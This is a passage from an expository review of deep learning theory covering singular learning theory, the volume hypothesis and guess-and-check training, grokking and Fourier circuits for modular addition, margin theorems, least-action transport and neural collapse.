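Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for such a crossover in a network small enough to calculate $\lambda$ exactly. It squeezes six inputs into two hidden numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^\top Wx + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU and only one input at a time is nonzero. Each input has its own column of $W$, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

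The learning coefficient $\lambda$ here is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. There are 12 weights and 6 biases, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so a hexagon has 17 such directions and $\lambda = 8.5$. In a pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move a little without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and $\lambda = 7$. The hexagon's loss is 0.048, compared with 0.069 for the pentagon. According to the free energy formula, the switch from pentagon to hexagon should come at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior by a Monte Carlo method, with ten datasets of each size, it came between 600 and 700. This is a good test of the theory because the learning coefficients were calculated from geometry rather than fitted to the samples.

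They then trained the same network by SGD. Some runs started near a square, and 400 others started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values for the polygons and their variants, and the estimated $\lambda$ generally rose each time the loss dropped. They proposed that whenever training moves from one kind of solution to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two as $n$ grows, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their calculations supported it for all but two of the transitions they saw, and were inconclusive for those two.

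But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although they had confirmed that switch in the posterior. They suggest that the move may be very unlikely at any one step. The plateaus are also weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because the saddle-to-saddle picture of linear networks predicts them without invoking a posterior.

### Stages in small transformers

In larger networks nobody can calculate $\lambda$, but it is possible to estimate it. Near a minimum with $m = 1$, the volume of settings with excess loss close to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. If a sampler weights these settings by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, where $\beta$ sets its temperature, their average excess loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. This suggests the estimate

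$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] - L(\theta^*)\right),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the trained network and the average is over the sampler's noisy walk around it. An added penalty on distance keeps the walk nearby.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while training two models, one of which was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided the language model's training into stages at the plateaus of $\hat\lambda$, then looked for changes in the network within each stage.

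| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token (word or piece of a word) tends to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text |
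| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The other model had about 50,000 parameters. It received a few points from a random linear function and had to predict the next value. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict roughly zero, the best prediction that doesn't use the points, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. Many of the weights in its final normalisation layer also went to zero.

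Other random seeds gave similar stages, and the estimate revealed changes that were not obvious in the loss. But the evidence is a coincidence in timing, which Hoogland and colleagues say does not yet establish a causal link. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although the theory defines $\lambda$ at a minimum. The estimator needs the network's current weights, so it can describe the stage training has reached but cannot predict the next one. In the polygon network, by contrast, Chen and colleagues could derive $\lambda$ without any training.

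The estimate also fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth stages. This is consistent with the formula, since a fall in $\lambda$ at constant loss would lower the free energy. But the usual crossover, like the saddle-to-saddle picture, goes from simple solutions to complex ones. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the vanishing normalisation weights explain part of the fall in the regression model, but they do not offer a full explanation.

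### Training without gradients

A more direct test of the volume hypothesis is to find solutions without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first showed that bad solutions exist by altering the loss to train small networks that fit 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary SGD did not produce such networks. They also used guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. They reported that, on small datasets, this and other gradient-free methods achieved test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

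A short argument shows why blind guessing can generalise. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace it to two papers from 2024. Suppose a random network computes the correct function with probability $p$, so that it takes about $1/p$ guesses to find it. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. The probability of accepting such a function before the correct one is therefore at most

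$$\frac{e^{-n\varepsilon}}{p}.$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 1 per cent with 184 examples, however many weights the network has. It is useful only if the correct function occupies a fairly large volume of parameter space, and it applies to guess-and-check, not to gradient descent.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often SGD and random sampling find each function. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to every test example. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated each function's probability under random sampling, given that it fits the training data. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude and were much higher for simple functions with low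 error. They correlated closely with the frequencies from SGD, Adam and other optimisers.

The comparison is limited because its estimate of the random-sampling probabilities used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For the squared error, it also covered only functions that both methods had found. Most runs stopped as soon as the network fitted the training data, so the comparison excludes any later movement towards wider margins.

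Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in Chiang and colleagues' comparison, which drew the initial weights uniformly between $-1$ and 1. That range makes a network's outputs so large that, once it classifies the training data correctly, its loss is tiny and the gradients nearly vanish, so SGD stops early with small margins. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not alter its classifications. When SGD started from a solution that guess-and-check had found, SGD nearly always improved that solution.

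Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network to separate the effects of architecture and optimiser. Widening the network improved results under SGD but barely improved them under guess-and-check, so the benefit of width came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins. Adding layers made results worse under guess-and-check and worse or no better under SGD, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. For matrix factorisation, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. This need not conflict with Peleg and Hein's results on depth, because they do not claim that depth always hurts and expect it to help when there are more data.

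### More data

These experiments are small because fitting more examples by guessing takes far more guesses. If the labels were random and binary, about one guess in 65,000 would fit 16 examples, but only one in four billion would fit 32. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes with much larger datasets. According to a summary by Pakman and colleagues, typical low-loss networks often generalised at least as well as SGD-trained ones, though in one example the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

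Pakman and colleagues tested the range between these studies, using networks whose 76,000 to 152,000 parameters could only be $+1$ or $-1$. Their sampler flips a few weights at a time, and the more often it has visited a level of accuracy, the less likely it is to accept a move there. The correction needed to make it visit all levels equally often gives the number of networks at each level. The table shows the results for their basic architecture, along with the typical test accuracy of randomly sampled networks that fit all the training images.

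| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

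They conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap in error rates does shrink, but their ratio makes the conclusion less secure. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. This ratio also rose overall in the two other architectures, but it fell on Fashion-MNIST. The gap may have shrunk partly because both methods improved.

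Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is not the most basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the task as well as the weights, so they consider it circular to say that networks generalise because the solutions that generalise occupy a large volume. Their preferred explanation is that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and many real tasks have simple solutions. Experimenters can test this by changing the network, and they cite a 2025 paper by Mingard and others in which a change that weakened the bias towards simple functions also harmed generalisation.

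### Is gradient descent a Bayesian sampler?

The main objection to all of this is that gradient descent does not sample from a posterior. Two papers explored when it might. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats SGD with a constant learning rate as a process that settles into a stationary distribution around an optimum, with settings chosen so that this distribution approximates the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states a stricter condition, that the gradient noise be constant and equally strong in every direction and that the temperature be right. Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements showed that real gradient noise is far from equal in all directions. The temperature may not match either. In the previous section's single-weight example it was 0.2, which corresponds to a posterior based on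 five examples, regardless of the dataset's size.

Even without gradient noise, training and Bayesian inference can learn things in different orders. The linear networks described earlier learn a slope of 1 on an input $x_1$ with variance 4 before a slope of 3 on an uncorrelated input $x_2$ with variance 1, because their learning speed depends on the slope times the variance. The Bayesian evidence depends instead on the squared slope times the variance. If the labels contain noise of variance 1, each example adds on average 2 to the log odds that the slope on $x_1$ is 1 rather than 0, and 4.5 to the log odds that the slope on $x_2$ is 3 rather than 0. As data accumulate, the posterior therefore comes to favor a nonzero slope on $x_2$ first. Each step of training still has a Bayesian counterpart, so this does not refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, but the posterior does not determine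 the order in which training takes those steps.

In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, Jesse Hoogland calls the connection between Bayesian inference and SGD his "biggest source of doubt", though he thinks it may be possible to extend the theory to any process that lowers the free energy. He also argues that the singularities of the loss shape training even if its dynamics are not Bayesian. The polygon network is evidence for this, since the same critical points appeared both in the posterior and in training.

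Defenders of the volume hypothesis have a better reply that doesn't depend on SGD being an accurate sampler. If the volumes of two functions differ by a factor of $10^{100}$, an optimiser could be biased towards the smaller one by a factor of a billion and still almost never find it. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that differences of this size are common, which would explain why networks that could memorise nonsense so rarely do. The reply is weaker when the volumes are closer. Peleg and Hein's properly initialised networks consistently reached solutions that random sampling seldom found, and these solutions generalised best.

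## Modular addition, explained by principle and by circuit

Margins, norms and volumes may predict which function a network learns, but usually not how the network computes it. Modular addition is an exception. Researchers have worked out how networks trained on this task compute the answer and have also derived much of that computation from a general principle, so we can compare the two explanations.

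The task is addition on a clock with $p$ hours, where $p$ is a prime number. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and must output the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. For $p = 7$, the answer to $3+5$ is 1. Each input is a one-hot vector, a list of $p$ numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in the position for $a$ or $b$. This encoding gives the network no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 3 comes just before 4.

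*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported that small networks can go from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples of such tasks well after fitting the training examples. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo $p = 113$ on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 1,400, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 steps.

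### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues then reverse-engineered the trained network. Its first layer turns each number into points on a few circles, with coordinates $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is a different whole number for each circle. The attention layer and the hidden units after it add the two angles by means of the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
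$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb .$$

For each candidate answer $c$, the output layer then computes

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc ,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. The network adds these scores over its frequencies and chooses the highest total.

For $p=7$, $a=3$, $b=5$ and $k=1$, the cosines are $-0.90$ and $-0.22$, and the sines are $0.43$ and $-0.97$. The identities give $0.62$ and $0.78$, the coordinates of the number 1, because $3+5=8$ is at the same place on the circle as 1. The scores are as follows.

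| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency ranks the right answer first, but only narrowly. With $p = 113$ and $k = 14$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores $-0.990$ at $k = 35$, so a network that uses both frequencies can easily separate it from the right one.

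### Evidence for the circuit

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one at each frequency, explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Ablation, which means removing part of a network's activity and measuring the effect, provides stronger evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

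Because they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss when the network could use only the key frequencies, and the training loss when it could use everything except them. Up to step 1,400, the network memorised and made no use of these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps it came to depend on them, while its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution and the test loss suddenly fell, so the circuit had formed well before the accuracy jumped.

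*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and apply them retroactively. Nanda and colleagues likewise acknowledge having no general way to predict when the jump will come.

The delay also has explanations that do not refer to the circuit. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute it to the size of the weights. Plotted against the norm of the weights, the training loss is typically shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before weight decay brings the norm down to where the test loss is low. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023)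 found grokking in linear regression, so a long delay doesn't require a Fourier circuit. The circuit explains what the transformer was learning during the delay, and the weight norm is a good candidate for why the delay occurred.

### A margin that forces single frequencies

A network could memorise the whole addition table, with two hidden units for each pair and no periodic structure. To explain why training produces waves instead, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) show in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that the memorising solution has a smaller margin than one made of waves.

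Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, squared activations and no biases. Hidden unit $i$ has three lists of $p$ weights, $u$, $v$ and $w$, and adds $(u_a + v_b)^2w_c$ to the score of candidate $c$. The dataset contains all $p^2$ pairs for a prime $p > 2$, and the network has at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest wrong score, for whichever pair makes this difference smallest. The theorem limits the total size of the weights by requiring

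$$\sum_i\|\omega_i\|^3 \le 1 ,$$

where $\omega_i$ contains all the weights of unit $i$. The largest possible margin is then

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)} .$$

Any network that attains it has two properties:

- Each unit has a single frequency $k$, with $u_a = \lambda\cos(\theta_u + 2\pi ka/p)$, $v_b = \lambda\cos(\theta_v + 2\pi kb/p)$ and $w_c = \lambda\cos(\theta_w + 2\pi kc/p)$, where $\theta_u + \theta_v = \theta_w$.
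- Every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ occurs in at least one unit.

Each unit uses a single frequency because its useful output is a product of three weights. In the expansion of $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$, the terms with $u_a^2$ and $v_b^2$ each involve only one input, so on average they cannot favour the correct sum. That leaves $2u_av_bw_c$. If a fraction $q_k$of a unit's squared weights is at frequency $k$, the unit's average contribution to the margin is at most proportional to $\sum_k q_k^{3/2}$. This is 1 for a single frequency but only 0.71 for an even split between two, so a unit that mixes frequencies can add less to the margin with the same total squared weight.

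The table for $p=7$ illustrates why all the frequencies appear. The wrong answers have an average score of $-1/(p-1)$ no matter how we divide a total amplitude of 1 among the frequencies. The highest wrong score is therefore lowest when all the wrong scores are equal, which happens only if every frequency has the same amplitude.

The memorising network has a margin of at most $0.385/p^2$ under the same limit on the weights. At $p=113$, the best network's margin is 7.6 times as large.

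This principle does well on the first two tests, because the proof does not follow training and excludes nearly every network that gives the right answers. But Morwani and colleagues connect it to training through an earlier theorem about the global minimum of the loss with a vanishingly small weight penalty, and gradient descent may not reach that minimum. In their experiment with $p=71$ and 500 hidden units, training did approach the predicted margin, and nearly every unit ended with a single frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary weight penalty, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 per cent of a unit's power.

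The fourth test, about the learned function, doesn't quite apply here, because the training data include every possible pair, so any network that fits them gives the same answers. The principle instead selects a method of computing them.

### Five frequencies or fifty-six

The two accounts agree well on individual units. In the transformer, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 hidden units. The accounts differ on how many frequencies the whole network uses. For $p=113$ the theorem requires all 56, but Nanda and colleagues' main network used five. Four other runs with the same settings used three or four, and the frequencies differed from run to run. Across the other settings they tried, networks trained with weight decay used two to five frequencies, and those trained with dropout, which randomly disables hidden units during training,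 used five to nine.

The difference substantially affects the margin. If we weight the main network's five frequencies equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59. That margin is 48 per cent of what all 56 frequencies would give with the same total amplitude.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about a different network, a complete dataset and an unusual norm for measuring the size of the weights. The theorem limits the sum of cubes. A quadratic unit's output grows as the cube of its weights, so splitting that output equally between two units leaves the sum unchanged. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, and the same split would raise that penalty by 26 per cent. The proof that every frequency appears therefore depends on the choice of norm.

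In a ReLU network, the output grows as the square of a unit's weights, so ordinary weight decay doesn't discourage spreading the computation across many units. Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network did use all the frequencies, almost uniformly. But the transformer's hidden units all take their input from the same embedding, where each extra frequency needs its own weights. Weight decay may therefore favour a few shared frequencies, but proving this would require a separate theorem.

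### The order in which frequencies appear

A maximum margin describes only an end point. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict the order in which two-layer networks learn their features when training starts from very small weights. Their approximation divides the hidden units into dormant ones, with weights still near zero, and active ones. A dormant unit with weights $\theta$ and output $f_\theta(x)$ has a utility

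$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)\right],$$

where $r(x)$ is the error that the active units leave. Each dormant unit turns in the direction that raises its utility, and the first to accumulate enough utility becomes active. The active units then jointly minimise the loss, which changes $r$, and the cycle repeats. This produces the plateaus and drops of saddle-to-saddle learning.

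For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number $a$ by a template of $p$ numbers shifted cyclically by $a$ places, instead of by a one-hot vector. They found that a quadratic network learns the strongest frequency in the template first and then the others in decreasing order of strength. If $|\hat x_k|$ is the strength of frequency $k$, the loss at each plateau is the sum of $|\hat x_k|^2/p$ over the frequencies the network has not yet learned. The lower bound on the wait for a frequency is proportional to $1/|\hat x_k|^3$, so halving the strength makes the bound eight times larger, other things being equal.

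In their test, $p$ was 20 and the template had three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives losses of 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and finally zero, and training closely followed this sequence. One can read the order from the template before training begins, which was not possible with the progress measures. The derivation has gaps, because Kunin and colleagues assume that units with the same frequency activate together and have proved convergence of the approximation to gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks. Their network also trains on every pair, so it cannot show grokking.

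With one-hot inputs, all frequencies have equal strength, so the rule no longer predicts an order and the starting weights must determine it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that, with cross-entropy loss and small starting weights, the frequencies evolve separately. A short calculation shows how one of them can then come to dominate a hidden unit. The utility is a product of three weights, so if a frequency has the same amplitude $r$ in all three lists and its phases match, $r$ grows at a rate proportional to $r^2$. If one frequency starts 10 per cent stronger than another, its amplitude diverges when the other has grown only elevenfold. This sensitivity to small initial differences would help explain why the transformer's frequencies changed from run to run.

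Similar results hold for other groups, which are sets of operations that can follow one another and be undone, such as the rearrangements of five objects. Irreducible representations, the basic ways of writing a group's operations as matrices, take the place of waves. Morwani and colleagues prove that each hidden unit uses only one representation. All the nontrivial representations appear if the group meets a certain condition, as the groups of rearrangements of up to five objects do. Other groups may need only some of them. Research in 2026 has concentrated on how training finds these features. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the task to sequences of operations and finds that networks learn a group's features greedily, in order of importance. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how gradient training discovers the relevant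 features without being given them in advance.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks that place the numbers on circles may still add them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar one-layer transformers trained with $p=59$. One had ordinary attention and used Nanda and colleagues' method, which the paper calls the clock. The other had fixed attention and averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

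The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, on a line through the centre that depends on $a+b$. The network can therefore identify the sum from the "pizza slice" that contains the average. The score becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c) ,$$

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For $p=7$ and $k=1$, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair. With the pizza it is 1 for $4+4$, 0.90 for $0+1$, 0.62 for $3+5$ and only 0.22 for $2+6$, although all four sums equal 1. Points on nearly opposite sides of the circle average to almost nothing, so their sum is hard to read.

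Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

For the quadratic network, the margin theorem determines much of the algorithm, not only its ingredients. It implies that every pair of inputs has the same margin, which a single pizza circle cannot provide. But Zhong and colleagues changed the algorithm by changing the attention while keeping the task and data fixed. Attention can multiply two inputs, as the clock requires, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. A margin principle would have to be worked out separately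 for each architecture, and the best solution might be a clock in one and a pizza in another.

Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes in the starting weights can lead to different algorithms, including some with no circles. If so, a principle that ignores the starting weights can't determine the algorithm even for a fixed architecture. Periodic features are common across these networks, but how the networks use them varies much more.

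### Physics, development and circuits

Simon and colleagues, who compare their learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, expect the two fields to support each other. Modular addition is a good example, because Nanda and colleagues found the waves, which gave Morwani and colleagues something precise to explain. The argument for learning mechanics is that even a complete description of one trained network doesn't let us predict what the next one will contain. Kunin and colleagues criticise interpretability for lacking a theory of what features are and when they emerge, and their prediction of the order of learning is the kind of result they think it needs. Simon and Kunin worked on both papers. Simon and colleagues' aims for learning mechanics include quantitative predictions from first principles and a clear statement of where the theory fails. Modular addition is only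 modest evidence that these aims are achievable for language models, because its symmetry is exact and known in advance, which is not true of ordinary text.

Naomi Saphra holds that a learned mechanism needs a developmental explanation, which includes how it arose during training. Some features of these networks are hard to explain without knowing how the networks trained. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' main network contains a sixth frequency that its later layers hardly use. Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles in their pizza network that contributed little to its answers. They conjecture that these circles formed early to correct the errors of the main three and that weight decay later made them unimportant. Someone looking for each part's function in the finished network would find none for these circles, and a maximum-margin principle would give no reason to expect them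 either.

Others hold that only an identified circuit explains a particular piece of behaviour. Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model map onto the parts of a mechanism would support this position. For example, the pizza network, reduced to one circle, fails on certain pairs. The circuit explains why by showing that those pairs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The margin theorem doesn't explain these failures, and neither does the fact that networks tend to learn Fourier features. The circuit also predicts which other pairs will fail and what would correct the errors. For someone who has to repair or rely on one particular network, this is usually the more useful explanation. The main difficulty is labour. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for one layer and one task, and they note that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder problems.

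## How data move through the layers of a trained network

After training, the weights stay fixed while data move through the layers. An image enters the network as a list of pixel values, and each layer turns this list into another, until the last layer gives a score for each possible answer. If we treat depth as time, we can ask whether some principle governs how the data change from layer to layer.

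The comparison is closest in residual networks, where block $k$ adds its output to its input:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k(x_k).$$

This has the same form as a step of gradient descent. If the network has many blocks and each changes its input only slightly, the points approximately follow a continuous flow, $dx/dt = v_t(x)$. The trained weights determine the velocity $v_t$, which need not be the gradient of any function.

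### Least action across layers

*A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (Karkar, Ayed and colleagues, 2020) proposed choosing, among all networks that solve a classification task, the one that moves the data with the least kinetic energy. This energy, called the transport cost, is the sum of the squared steps $\|v_k(x_k)\|^2$ over all blocks and data points. It has a true minimum because there is no potential energy to subtract, whereas the action for training with momentum was often only stationary. The end points don't have to be known, since the data may finish anywhere that lets the final classifier separate the classes.

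If a point moves a distance $d$ through $K$ blocks, the sum of its squared step lengths is smallest when it takes $K$ equal steps in a straight line, which gives $d^2/K$. Moving 3 units in nine equal steps gives a sum of 1, while a single jump gives 9. Choosing the destinations is then a problem of optimal transport. Suppose points at 0 and 1 on a line have to fill the places 2 and 3. Keeping them in order gives squared distances of $4 + 4 = 8$, while swapping them gives $9 + 1 = 10$. The minimising map therefore tends to keep the data's arrangement intact. Karkar and colleagues prove that a minimum exists under certain assumptions and that the resulting map is fairly smooth outside an exceptional set. They suggest that this smoothness may help to explain generalisation.

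The ordinary training loss has no term for kinetic energy. When Karkar and colleagues trained nine-block networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from various kinds of random starting weights, the networks with lower transport cost had higher test accuracy. They attribute the low cost largely to small starting weights, which make the first steps small, and add that gradient descent does not change this much. The correlation may therefore reflect other benefits of good starting weights. They also cite earlier findings that the later blocks of a residual network move the data less than the early ones. A least-energy path would have steps of equal length, so ordinary networks seem to have low but not minimal energy.

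In a separate set of experiments, they added the transport cost to the loss. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 56.4 | 70.0 |
| MNIST | 500 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,500 | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 73.0 | 76.1 |

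On the full MNIST dataset, the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 99.4 to 99.3 per cent. Each run's reported score is its best test accuracy during training, which overstates the performance of both methods. The gains on small training sets are decent evidence that the penalty helps when data are scarce. They are also evidence against a least-action account of ordinary training, because the penalty would not have helped a network that already had the lowest energy.

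Like sharpness, the transport cost can change when the network's function does not. In a network whose blocks normalise their inputs, we can shrink every hidden vector tenfold and enlarge the classifier's weights tenfold. The function stays the same, but the transport cost falls a hundredfold. Karkar and colleagues prevented this in most experiments by keeping the layers before the residual blocks fixed. In the CIFAR-100 runs in the table they trained those layers too, so part of the penalty's effect there may have been to shrink the hidden vectors.

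One of their smaller tests also shows a limit of the flow picture. A nine-block network had to move two concentric circles of points in the plane so that a straight line could separate them. A continuous flow in the plane cannot do this to complete circles, because paths cannot cross and the inner circle stays enclosed. With well-chosen starting weights, the network still reached 100 per cent accuracy on test points. Either its steps were large enough for points to jump across the other circle, or the 1,000 points left gaps to pass through. Large starting weights reduced the accuracy to 98 per cent, and the energy penalty raised it to 99.7 per cent.

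### Neural collapse

Late in training, the layer just before the output often maps all training examples of a class to almost the same point. The class means are equally far from their common centre and from each other. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 as neural collapse. With $C$ classes, the angle at the centre between any two means has cosine $-1/(C-1)$. Three means form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and ten are separated by angles of 96.4 degrees.

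We can derive this arrangement without following training if we simplify the problem drastically. We ignore everything below the last layer and suppose that the network can give each example any features $h$. Let $w_c$ be the classifier's weights for class $c$. We then minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on the squared lengths of the weights and features. The penalty on the features stands in for weight decay in the lower layers.

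For fixed classifier weights, every example of a class poses the same strictly convex problem. That problem has one solution, so all these examples get the same features $h_c$. The loss for class $c$ is then

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k\ne c} e^{-(w_c - w_k)\cdot h_c}\Big).$$

Because the exponential is convex, a given average gap between the right score and the wrong ones does most good when all the wrong scores are equal. For a similar reason, the gap should be the same for every class. The penalty is spent most efficiently when $h_c = w_c$ and the weights add up to zero, since a shift common to all classes costs something and changes no prediction. So every $w_c$ has the same length $r$, and every pair has the same inner product $q$. Taking the inner product of $\sum_k w_k = 0$ with $w_c$ gives

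$$r^2 + (C-1)\,q = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q}{r^2} = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The argument needs classes of equal size, at least $C-1$ dimensions, and a penalty weak enough that shrinking everything to zero doesn't give a lower total loss. It does well on the first two of the four tests because it avoids the dynamics and allows only one arrangement, up to rotation. But it assumes that training reaches the minimum, and it doesn't use the inputs, so a network flexible enough to fit randomly assigned labels would have the same simplex at its minimum as one that recognises animals.

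### Equal progress in every layer

Collapse describes only the last layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, asked how the classes come apart on the way there. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the points around their class means and $\Sigma_B$ that of the class means around the overall mean. The separation fuzziness is

$$D = \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^+),$$

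where $\Sigma_B^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. For data on a line, $D$ is just the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and complete collapse makes it zero.

He and Su found that in trained networks the fuzziness $D$ after $l$ layers is approximately $\rho^l D_0$, so each layer reduces it by the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers, and 19 layers reduced it to about 2 per cent. In plots for networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, each trained with three optimisers, the correlation between $\ln D$ and the layer number was $-0.997$ or stronger. The pattern was absent at the start of training and clear by epoch 100, but the last layer's fuzziness kept changing until after epoch 400.

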